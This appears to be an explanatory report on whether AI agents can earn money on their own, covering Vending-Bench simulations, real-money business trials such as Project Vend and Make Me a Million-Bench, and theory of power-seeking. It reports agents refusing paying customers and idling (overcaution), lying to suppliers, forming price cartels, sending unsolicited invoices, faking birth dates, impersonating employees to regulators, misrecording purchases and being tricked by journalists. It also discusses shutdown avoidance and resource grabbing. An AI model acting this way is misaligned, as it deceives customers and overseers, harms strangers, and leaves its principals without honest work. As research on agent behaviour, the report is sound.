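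Every model in the table multiplied its money more than tenfold, the increase Suleyman's test requires. But multiplying $500 is much easier than multiplying $100,000, because one vending machine could never use that much money. The models also cost money to run. A year of Astra costs $810 in fees to OpenAI, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After these fees, Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol shrinks from $1,087 to $381, which is well within the variation between runs.

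Overall, the best models' earnings have risen steadily, by $822 a month according to a straight line fitted by Andon Labs. But Opus 5.5 made less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Fable 5.1 tied with Astra in Epoch's October test but made only about a third as much money as Astra in Andon Labs' test. Office work and shopkeeping evidently require somewhat different abilities, even though both involve planning.

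Simulations have the major advantage of being cheap to repeat. Ten simulated years with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $1,040, while ten attempts at Suleyman's test would require $1 million in stakes.

### Lies, cartels and competition

Some of the plans that made money were dishonest. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

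In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged these amounts "for months". It had dealt with the previous supplier for about three weeks. In another run, after its supplier refused its request for a discount, Opus told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competing supplier matched them.

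Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused most refunds. It also hid duplicate shipments it had received by mistake, and wrote in its notes that this was its policy. Notes can therefore preserve misconduct as well as useful lessons, since a model that follows its notes will repeat the behavior long after the original decision. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold products it had promised to withdraw.

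The instructions state that only the final balance will count, which gives models an incentive to lie. But GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, so high profits in this simulation don't require dishonesty.

In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score. In four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. All three had made more without competitors, and GPT-6 Sol had the largest drop, about 27 percent.

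Sellers can avoid a price war by agreeing to keep prices high, which is usually illegal for real businesses. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined such a cartel in all six of its Arena games. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a match in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. That takes some planning, since the model gains only if the others keep to the agreement for a while. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its games and rejected it every time, but it was willing to lie to suppliers, so good conduct in one part of a business is weak evidence of good conduct in another.

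### What the simulation has already decided

A model in Vending-Bench 2 makes hundreds of business decisions, but it does not choose which business to run. Its instructions specify the machine, the address, the storage space, the kind of supplier to use and the end date. The table compares how fully the two kinds of test cover the six planning abilities.

| Ability | METR's software tasks | Vending-Bench 2 | "Make money" |
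|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a subgoal | The task states the problem | The model chooses products, prices and suppliers | The agent also chooses the line of business |
| Splitting it into steps | Tested well | Tested well | Needed for any business |
| Remembering over weeks | Tested only within one task | Tested over a simulated year | Needed for as long as the business lasts |
| Noticing failure | Programs often report errors | The balance falls or customers complain | Often unclear for months |
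| Dropping a bad plan | The model can change its method | The model can change a product or supplier | The agent may have to close the business |
| Judging when to stop | When the task is complete | After one year | At no obvious point |

The simulation is a demanding test of the middle four abilities but a much weaker test of the first, because Andon Labs picked a business in which a competent manager can make a profit. Poor sales in the simulation can therefore safely be blamed on the model's products, prices or suppliers, whereas the potter's agent may have been wrong to sell teapots at all.

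A designer could give models a choice between ten simulated businesses, some of them hopeless. That would test choosing among options, but the designer would still have thought of the options. To let an agent invent a business in a simulation, the designer would have to decide in advance how customers would respond to anything it might think of, which isn't necessary when the customers are real.

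## Trials with real money

Since 2025, Anthropic and two companies that test AI agents, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, have given agents real money and let them sell to real customers. The trial closest to the open-goal definition is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on November 30, 2026. Three models thought up and ran fifteen businesses, all of which lost money.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

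GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and competed to make the most profit in 77 hours. According to Faisal, each business had a US bank account, a debit card, an account with the payment company Stripe, web hosting, a browser and an email address. The models could also create other agents to share the work.

Andon Labs published the sales and losses of every business, and Faisal gives the revenue:

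| Model | Loss of each business | Average loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 | $128 |

Together the businesses took in about $826 and lost $2,742, so they must have spent about $3,570. That is less than a quarter of their $15,000, and none of them ran out of money.

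Two of Fable's businesses earned most of the revenue. Same Day Funeral Programs sold two orders for $338 but spent about $841, the largest loss of the fifteen businesses. Rescheck Desk, which prepared the energy-code reports builders need for permits, made four sales for $316 and spent about $450. If more than $134 of that went on one-time costs, such as testing advertisements that didn't work, the business was already covering its running costs. Four sales are too few to show that it would have continued to do so.

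Every sale in the trial came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, so its 11 sales came from roughly 650 clicks. A typical business run by people converts about 4 percent. At that rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, close to the $1,710 that Fable's businesses spent, though the extra orders would have cost something to deliver. This fits Andon Labs' conclusion that the models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

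The losses don't include the cost of running the models. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, which was about as long, that cost averaged $400 per agent. A similar bill would have roughly tripled Fable's average loss.

### Why the model that sold nothing came first

Andon Labs ranked the three models by average profit. All three lost money on average, so a model that left all its money in the bank would have ranked first. Astra came closest to doing that, spending only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs wrote that it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a short report from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that the lab attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

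Astra had too little data to learn much about demand. Fable spent about $2.60 per click, counting all its costs. At that price, Astra's advertising would have brought in about 125 visitors across its five businesses. Even if its products had been as appealing as Fable's, it would have had about a 12 percent chance of making no sales. Its lack of sales is therefore only modest evidence that its ideas were worse.

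Its caution made sense under the scoring rule, since none of the others made a profit either. But an investor would have little use for a founder who decided on the first day that nothing would sell. A better trial might require a minimum level of sales, or run long enough for a good business to recover its starting costs.

The order of the top two could also be due to chance. Their average losses differ by $113, but with only five businesses per model, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of its random variation) is about $88. Fable's average loss also depends heavily on the funeral business, and would have been about $128 without it. Chance is a less likely explanation for Neon's larger losses, because four of its five businesses lost more than any of Astra's.

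Astra interpreted the rules very strictly. Citing the 24-hour delivery limit, it refused people who were ready to pay, including a Santa actor who could have met the deadline. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. It asked for human help 21 times, although Faisal writes that the trial allowed none. Faisal gives no such count for the other models, but describes Neon as the most independent because it completed tasks that the others sent to a person. Presumably the ban stopped people from running the businesses for the models but still let them complete a form.

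Neon also used its independence in worse ways. It twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity".

The results come from a few days shortly before Christmas, when a business such as Fable's Santa Picked Up has far more potential customers than it would in February. Santa Picked Up made four of Fable's 11 sales. Repeating the trial in other months would show how much the season mattered.

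### Seven agents and almost no rules

Bottleneck Labs had already tried something similar with less money and far fewer restrictions, and published the results in September 2026. Seven agents, each built on a different model, received $300, an unlocked Mac mini, a bank account, a Stripe account, an email address and web search tools. They had 72 hours and one instruction: "Make as much money as you can, starting now." This wording is even closer to the open-goal definition than Andon Labs' version, since it didn't require the agents to start a business.

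Bottleneck Labs reports that the systems earned nothing. Their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, and the cost of the models brought the total loss to nearly $3,200.

The agents sent 2,797 emails and bought advertisements that appeared 76 times, but only 11 genuine visitors reached their sites. Even if each visitor had a 4 percent chance of buying, there would be about a 64 percent chance that none of them bought anything. The trial therefore provided very little evidence about whether the products were any good, though it did show that the agents were bad at reaching potential customers.

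Qwen 3.8, a model from Alibaba, offered paid reviews of code that people had posted publicly. When its email provider limited its messages, the agent bought a subscription to another service, sent 113 more and got blocked again. It then noticed that Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, and sent 50 invoices to strangers for work they hadn't ordered. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free review.

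Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in unsolicited invoices after reaching its own email limit, bringing the total to $12,431. It ran a resume-rewriting business and had collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from the forum Hacker News. One job seeker complained of getting about three messages a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled the invoices, so nobody knows how many recipients would have paid.

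The instruction included no limits, but a human assistant told to make money would know not to bill strangers. GPT-5.6 Sol was more restrained. It sent 20 messages offering to fix companies' web pages within 48 hours, but got no replies. Other agents hardly worked, and almost all of them paused themselves for most of the trial. Pausing can save money while an agent waits for an answer, but one agent, Muse, paused for more than 40 hours in a row, which was more than half of the time available.

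Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour test in July in which a single agent took over GutCheck, an iPhone app already on sale, with $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent ended the day with $250.50 and no new revenue. The number of users rose from 61 to 66. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, which presumably includes the cost of running the model.

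"Grow" is as vague a goal as "make money", and the agent exploited that vagueness. To raise the user count, it spent $99.50 on a campaign that recruited 50 testers and gave them an incentive to pay for the app, so it was in effect paying people to become customers. It also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free, which attracts users but brings in no money.

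The agent was better at programming. It found several parts of the app to improve but judged, probably correctly, that the business needed customers more than new features. It never found an effective way to attract customers.

### An office shop that stopped losing money

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. It was instructed to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and exchange messages with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

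The shop lost money, often for simple reasons. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. After one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, and the shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a large number of metal cubes, which it then sold at a loss.

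Claudius also gave Anthropic's employees a 25 percent discount, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced a plan to end the discount codes, then offered them again within days. For a while it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist. For reasons that are still unclear, it began around April 1 to claim that it was a person and would deliver products in a blue blazer.

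Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of these problems. Andon Labs was less optimistic in August, when it had several agents running shops. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in. The agents handled small tasks well but planned poorly, and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

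Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a clear improvement. Claudius used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect payment before ordering a product. The business grew to include machines in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was a procedure requiring Claudius to research both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic.

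Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash tended to miss the same things as Claudius. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other custom products, was more successful, and several of its products made a decent profit. These included tungsten cubes, though they became easier to sell profitably after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them.

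Claudius still relied heavily on people. They delivered the goods, filled the shelves and checked every purchase, since Claudius could not pay suppliers itself. They also stopped it from making some bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to accept until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspected that Claudius made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice" because it had been trained to be helpful.

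Reporters at The Wall Street Journal exploited this when Anthropic let them test the shop in their newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at more than $1,000. A shop that is open to the public has to cope with people like this, even though few customers would put so much effort into tricking a vending machine.

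By June 2026 the original machine was apparently doing well. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs cofounder Petersson said that after six months its success had "started to become a bit boring". The machine is the best candidate for an agent that has made a lasting profit. But Petersson gave no figures, and it is unclear from Anthropic's earlier account whether the cost of the models was deducted from the profits. The shop also had advantages that few founders have, since other people had chosen its business and location, and hundreds of potential customers worked nearby.

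Before the June interview, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick a newer agent, Vendo, that was buying supplies for a conference. They were less successful than those at the Journal. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery and refused to buy firearms or marijuana. It was less reliable when it had to handle dozens of orders at once. It lost track of several and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time.

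### A shop and a café open to the public

Andon Labs also signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent powered by Claude, in charge of opening a store there. Luna received a company credit card, internet access and $100,000, the same amount as in Suleyman's test. The store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes two press accounts from about five months later. By then the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The shop sold an odd mix of board games, paperbacks, soap dispensers and a few snacks. A reporter from the news site SFGate found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon, although the location was good. To buy a soda, the reporter had to order it by telephone from Luna, which at first misheard the order as "lollipop".

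At that average loss of $8,000 a month, the remaining money would run out in less than eight months, well before the lease ends. But some of the $40,000 must have been spent fitting out and stocking the shop, so the money may last longer.

Accounts differ on how independently Luna runs the shop. Petersson said that Andon Labs' businesses had no human decision-makers, but SFGate reported that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and compared the AI's role to keeping a checklist. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because going there would leave the sales floor unwatched. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it.

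Carson still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off. Luna has hired staff, and in August it fired someone for arriving late, leaving early and charging snacks to the shop's card. Legally, the employees work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. This is a sensible protection for them, but it also means Luna can keep them even if the shop never earns enough to cover their wages.

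The café in Stockholm had a busier start. Its agent, Mona, read the lease, listed the permits and deadlines, advertised for baristas and hired two. PYMNTS reports takings of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,659, in the first two weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the takings include both deals, those deals made up more than a quarter of the total, and a café cannot count on such sales every two weeks.

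The figures behind PYMNTS's headline "business boomed" are sales, not profit. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders, one of which arrived at 5 a.m. on a barista's day off. Mona also placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. In emails to city regulators, it posed as two of its employees. Lichtenberg reports that the café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities, which is a good sign about working conditions but doesn't excuse the emails.

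### Companies with one employee

Businesses that make money with AI agents usually have a person in charge. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes ChatPRD, whose software helps product managers write specifications and plan projects. It has more than 100,000 users. Its founder, Claire Vo, is the only full-time human employee and works with nine AI agents, each with its own job, such as answering sales inquiries or managing her calendar.

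This is good evidence that agents can replace some of the staff a company would otherwise hire, but much weaker evidence about whether they could replace Vo, who founded the business and decided what each agent should do. If the potter ran a shop this way, the agents would do tasks and perhaps whole projects, while the potter would still be the one pursuing the open-ended goal.

The same article cites Stripe's finding that the number of people earning more than $1 million from a one-person business more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the number earning more than $10 million nearly tripled. Stripe doesn't attribute all of this growth to AI, and a person still runs each of these businesses.

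More independent businesses may follow. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform on which its own agents run their businesses. If outside companies use it and publish their accounts, a lasting profit should become easier to verify, because many more agents will be running businesses for different owners in different markets.

### Why the businesses lost money

A loss can have causes that have little to do with intelligence, so it matters which ones applied in each trial.

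Poor judgment clearly explains many of the losses. Claudius chose to sell tungsten below cost, and Mona chose to buy eggs that the café couldn't cook. But Project Vend's results improved a great deal with newer models, a display of costs and a rule about checking prices, so at least some of these mistakes are fairly easy to fix. The choice of business may be harder to fix, because a checklist that makes an agent look up what a board game costs won't show whether anyone in the neighborhood wants one.

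Finding customers was a bigger obstacle. Agents have done best when they had customers from the beginning, as in Project Vend and Andon Labs' simulated vending business. Bottleneck Labs' agents had to attract strangers to unknown websites and almost completely failed. Fable did better by buying advertisements, but the advertisements cost more than its customers spent. Many human founders solve this problem with friends, former colleagues and a reputation, none of which a new agent has.

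The rules of *Make Me a Million-Bench* probably reduced the models' sales. Andon Labs banned a kind of unsolicited message that real companies often send, and Astra lost customers because of how it read the delivery rule. But Bottleneck Labs' agents had no limit on messages and earned nothing from thousands of emails, so lifting the ban might have increased complaints more than profit.

The losses in the shortest trials aren't surprising, because three days is very little time to start a company. Even with a good business, founders have to pay for advertisements before they know which ones work. An evaluator could test how much the deadline matters by giving experienced human founders the same $1,000 and 77 hours. Lack of time can't fully explain the losses at Andon Market, which had five months, but a physical shop also has higher costs than a website.

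Some websites and banks weren't built for AI customers. The agent that ran GutCheck couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login problems kept it from advertising with Apple or Meta. It got permission from Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, to promote the app on the group's forum. A person with the same abilities would have posted the message within a minute, but a check designed to block bots stopped the agent, so it asked Roberts to post it, and he agreed.

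The agent also had trouble paying for things. It created a virtual card but couldn't get the security code because of a fault in the bank's software that Bottleneck Labs hadn't caught. Its login to another card service had expired, and when it tried to log in again, it mistakenly used the wrong email address and reached an empty account. It also failed to notice that its web browser had used up the computer's memory, which froze its work for three hours, an eighth of the trial.

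These barriers make the results hard to interpret. If an agent fails because a website rejects it, better judgment may not help, but a human partner with a phone and a passport might. Andon Labs removed some barriers by giving each business a working bank account and payment system, and the businesses still lost money. So access was not the only problem, although it may have been the main one for GutCheck.

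### The trials compared

| Trial | Goal | Money and time | Access and human help | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Make Me a Million-Bench*, 2026 | Make the most profit from businesses of the models' own choosing | $1,000 for each of 15 businesses; 77 hours | Bank account, card, payments, web and email; Astra asked for help 21 times | $2,742 lost, before computing costs | Neon gave false birth dates; Fable refused to |
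| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents, 2026 | "Make as much money as you can" | $300 each; 72 hours | Unlocked computer, bank account, payments and email; staff stopped two agents | No revenue; nearly $3,200 lost, including computing | $12,431 in false invoices; 2,797 emails |
| Bottleneck Labs, GutCheck, 2026 | Grow an existing app | $350; 24 hours | Unlocked computer, bank account, card and email; a forum's founder posted for the agent | No new revenue; $447 lost | Paid testers to raise the user count; mass email |
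| Project Vend, first phase, 2025 | Profit from an office shop | An initial balance; about a month | Web search, notes and prices; people supplied and stocked the shop | Lost money | Invented a payment account; claimed to be a person |
| Project Vend, second phase, 2025 | Profit from office shops in three cities | Several months | Better tools and two more agents; people checked purchases and stocked shelves | Few loss-making weeks | Nearly agreed to an illegal contract; offered pay below the minimum wage |
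| Andon Market, from April 2026 | Open and run a shop | $100,000; open-ended | Company card and internet; human clerks, and people who approved decisions | Down to $60,000 after about five months | Fired an employee for misconduct |
| Stockholm café, 2026 | Run a café | First two weeks | Lease and budget from Andon Labs; two baristas | About $4,659 in sales; profit unknown | Posed as employees in emails to regulators |

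## What the definition assumes about acquiring resources

Money is an unusual goal because it is useful for almost every other goal, so a system that can earn it can also pursue aims it lacks the skills to achieve directly. None of the agents in these trials earned enough to do much with the money. But if the potter's agent had made $1 million, it could have bought a kiln, hired a lawyer or rented a thousand computers, even if it knew little about ceramics, law or hardware. An agent equally good at making teapots would have only a large stock of teapots, which are useful for far fewer goals.

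The definition works only if the system can spend money as well as earn it. A trading program might make a fortune but be unable to hire anyone. An agent that can't tell good legal advice from bad may waste its money on a lawyer.

For most people, money is an instrumental goal, one they pursue because it helps them achieve another. When the potter tells an agent to make money, making money becomes the agent's main goal. Some AI safety researchers have long argued that capable agents would seek money and other resources even if nobody told them to.

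### Why almost any goal might lead to resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out to show that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. His example in a talk at the 2008 Memphis conference, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, published as a transcript, was a robot that cares only about chess. The argument has five steps:

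1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. As it improves itself, it removes inconsistencies that waste its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever.
3. Almost every goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter.
4. The system has no built-in concern for the people it might hurt in getting them.
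5. It will therefore try to acquire resources, even at other people's expense.

Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a chess robot would benefit from money because it could pay for chess books, tutors and more computing power. The robot would therefore have a reason to rob banks and break into computers, though it could also get resources by trading for them.

The claim that resources help is the most secure part of the argument, though it has exceptions. For example, an agent that has to sell fifty teapots by Christmas gains nothing from a second factory. The claim that the agent will lack concern for other people is a much stronger assumption, and Omohundro didn't think this lack of concern was inevitable. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and recommended giving AI systems cooperative goals.

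The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these instrumental goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Predicting a catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

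An agent told to make money will try to make it, so the dispute is about what it would do to get it. Thorstad expects language models to understand that some methods are unacceptable. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

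But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of what it will do as an agent. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers for work they never ordered, though it could presumably have explained why that is wrong. This is far from a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute Thorstad, but it shows that an agent trying to make money may not act on its moral knowledge.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

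Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and give "money is power" as an example. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world in which an agent moves between states and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on its current state and action. A reward function gives every state a number, which represents how desirable it is. The power of a state is:

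$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\right]$$

- *s* is the agent's current state.
- *R* is a reward function, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*.
- *V*\* is the most total reward that the agent can expect to collect if it starts in *s*.
- *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later.
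- 𝔼 is the average over many possible reward functions.

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't control, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

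The main theorem is about the outcomes agents settle into. Suppose the potter's agent can close the shop for good or keep it open, and an open shop can settle permanently into selling teapots, mugs or lamps. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. Closing has the highest reward in six of them, and an open outcome does in the other 18. An optimal agent would therefore keep the shop open under three-quarters of the assignments. With a thousand open outcomes, it would close the shop under only about one in a thousand assignments.

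Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one group of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another group, optimal agents will end up in the larger group under at least as many arrangements of the rewards. Since a system that has been shut down usually has only one possible future, optimal agents will tend to avoid shutdown. The proof has several conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
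- The agent acts optimally.
- It maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so temporary gains and losses don't matter.
- The smaller group of outcomes must match part of the larger one exactly when the states are relabeled, and neither group may share states with the remaining outcomes.

No real business meets these conditions exactly. The theorem also counts arrangements of rewards without estimating how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so the arrangements designers choose may be unusual. The theorem also does not prove that agents will accumulate resources, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal under only a third of random reward functions.

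Turner and Tadepalli's later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, relaxes the requirement that agents act optimally and considers agents whose choices range from optimal to random. Its results depend on whether an agent is retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it toward different outcomes. Retargetability matters for the open-goal definition because much of such a system's appeal is that it would accept almost any goal. But people don't choose goals at random, so it is still hard to say how often such a system would seek power in practice.

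### How large the goal has to be

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the convergence argument implies dangerous behavior only if an agent meets two conditions. Its goals must be large enough to benefit from a great deal of power or resources, and it must pursue those resources even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Ngo considers it unclear whether AGI will meet these conditions. Evolution may have given people a direct desire for power, so although human ambition makes such an AGI seem natural, it doesn't show that an AI would come to seek power by reasoning about its goals.

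Skeptics add that current agents told to make money don't scheme for anything beyond the task. The trials with real money mostly support this, since even the spam and false invoices were crude attempts to get paid. However, none of these agents could start a profitable business, so their behavior is weak evidence about agents that could.

The main reply is that training for open-ended success could produce the kind of goals Ngo describes. If developers reward an agent for its profits over a simulated decade, an agent that plans for the whole decade will usually beat one that plans a week ahead. Companies also have a reason to want agents that plan far ahead, since a chief executive has to think years ahead. An agent that has always earned rewards by accumulating money might learn to value accumulation itself, and continue on a much larger scale outside the simulation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking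 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that agents will tend to seek power under most reward settings, to the extent that they optimize the rewards from their training.

Thorstad describes a similar, small-scale case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Money resembles the keys, because the potter wants it for what it can buy. Thorstad doubts that language models would make this mistake, since they learn from text on almost every subject and can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. That is a good reason to expect fewer simple errors, but a weaker reason to expect a model to treat money only as a means, because plenty of human writing treats getting rich as an end in itself.

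### Three ways to ask for money

How much an agent can gain from extra resources also depends on the instruction. The potter could, for example, tell it to "make $1 million by June", "make as much as possible" or "make a reasonable profit within these rules".

If the agent takes the first instruction literally, only reaching $1 million counts. If it has $950,000 in May, it should look for the safest way to earn another $50,000. If it has $600,000 on the last day, it should accept a bet with a 60 percent chance of reaching $1 million and a 40 percent chance of losing everything, because $600,000 is as much a failure as zero. The potter would almost certainly rather keep the $600,000.

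Once the agent has $1 million, more money brings no direct benefit, but it can still make success more certain. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that customers will demand $40,000 in refunds before the deadline. Earning another $40,000 would raise the agent's chance of success from 90 to 100 percent. An even larger reserve would help if the agent might also face a lawsuit, and it could pay an accountant to check that the money was really there. Each addition helps less than the last, so a small downside would be enough to make the agent stop. But if acquiring more resources has almost no downside, a capped goal still gives the agent a reason to do it.

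The goal "make as much money as possible" doesn't specify an amount that is enough. An agent that has $1 million and maximizes its average result would risk all of it on a 60 percent chance of doubling it, because the average outcome is $1.2 million. Over three such bets, it would have about a 22 percent chance of ending with $8 million and a 78 percent chance of ending with nothing. Without a deadline, it would also have no reason to stop, and it would lose all its future profits if it were switched off.

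If the goal is "make a reasonable profit within these rules", the agent has to judge what the potter would consider reasonable. Once it has earned that much, breaking a rule to earn more would make the result worse. It may still need a reserve for refunds and rent, but a few months' costs would usually be enough. Much depends on the rules, but the potter can't anticipate every bad idea, and the agent may interpret a rule in its own favor.

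| Instruction | Near the target | After passing it | Reason to hold spare resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make $1 million by June" | Play safe if success is likely; gamble if time is running out | Protect the $1 million | Insurance against losses before the deadline |
| "Make as much as possible" | No target | Keep earning | Every extra dollar counts and can earn more |
| "Make a reasonable profit within these rules" | Follow the rules and judge what is enough | Stop expanding, or ask the potter | Paying refunds and other expected costs |

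The potter could reduce the incentive to hoard by telling the agent to hand over everything above $20,000 at the end of each month. A real language model may not follow these instructions literally, since its training also affects how it interprets them. Evaluators often use something close to "make as much as possible" because it makes systems easy to rank, even though it gives an agent the most reason to keep acquiring resources.

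### Ability, disposition and ownership

The open-goal definition requires a system to be able to acquire resources, which is different from being disposed to acquire them without being asked. The trading program has the ability but no tendency to seek anything beyond its trades. Qwen tried hard to get money from strangers but received nothing. An evaluator could test for the disposition by giving an agent a job that costs $200, offering it access to $10,000 and measuring how much it takes.

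Even an agent strongly disposed to acquire resources may prefer to pay for them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that is far more capable than people, needs zinc, and doesn't care about human welfare. It gains most by stealing the zinc and escaping punishment, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished. If people can reliably punish theft, the AI will buy the zinc.

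The potter's agent might face a similar choice. Suppose an honest deal would earn $5,000, while a fraudulent one would earn $8,000 if undetected and lose $20,000 if caught. Fraud would earn more on average only if the chance of getting caught were below about 11 percent. These incentives favor honesty where banks and customers can detect fraud, but they give little protection against an agent that is very good at hiding it.

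Thompson argues that the worst outcome requires three conditions: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival AI, and the AI doesn't care about its long-term future. A patient AI would leave people enough to keep producing so it could take more later. This would avoid the worst outcome but could still leave people much poorer.

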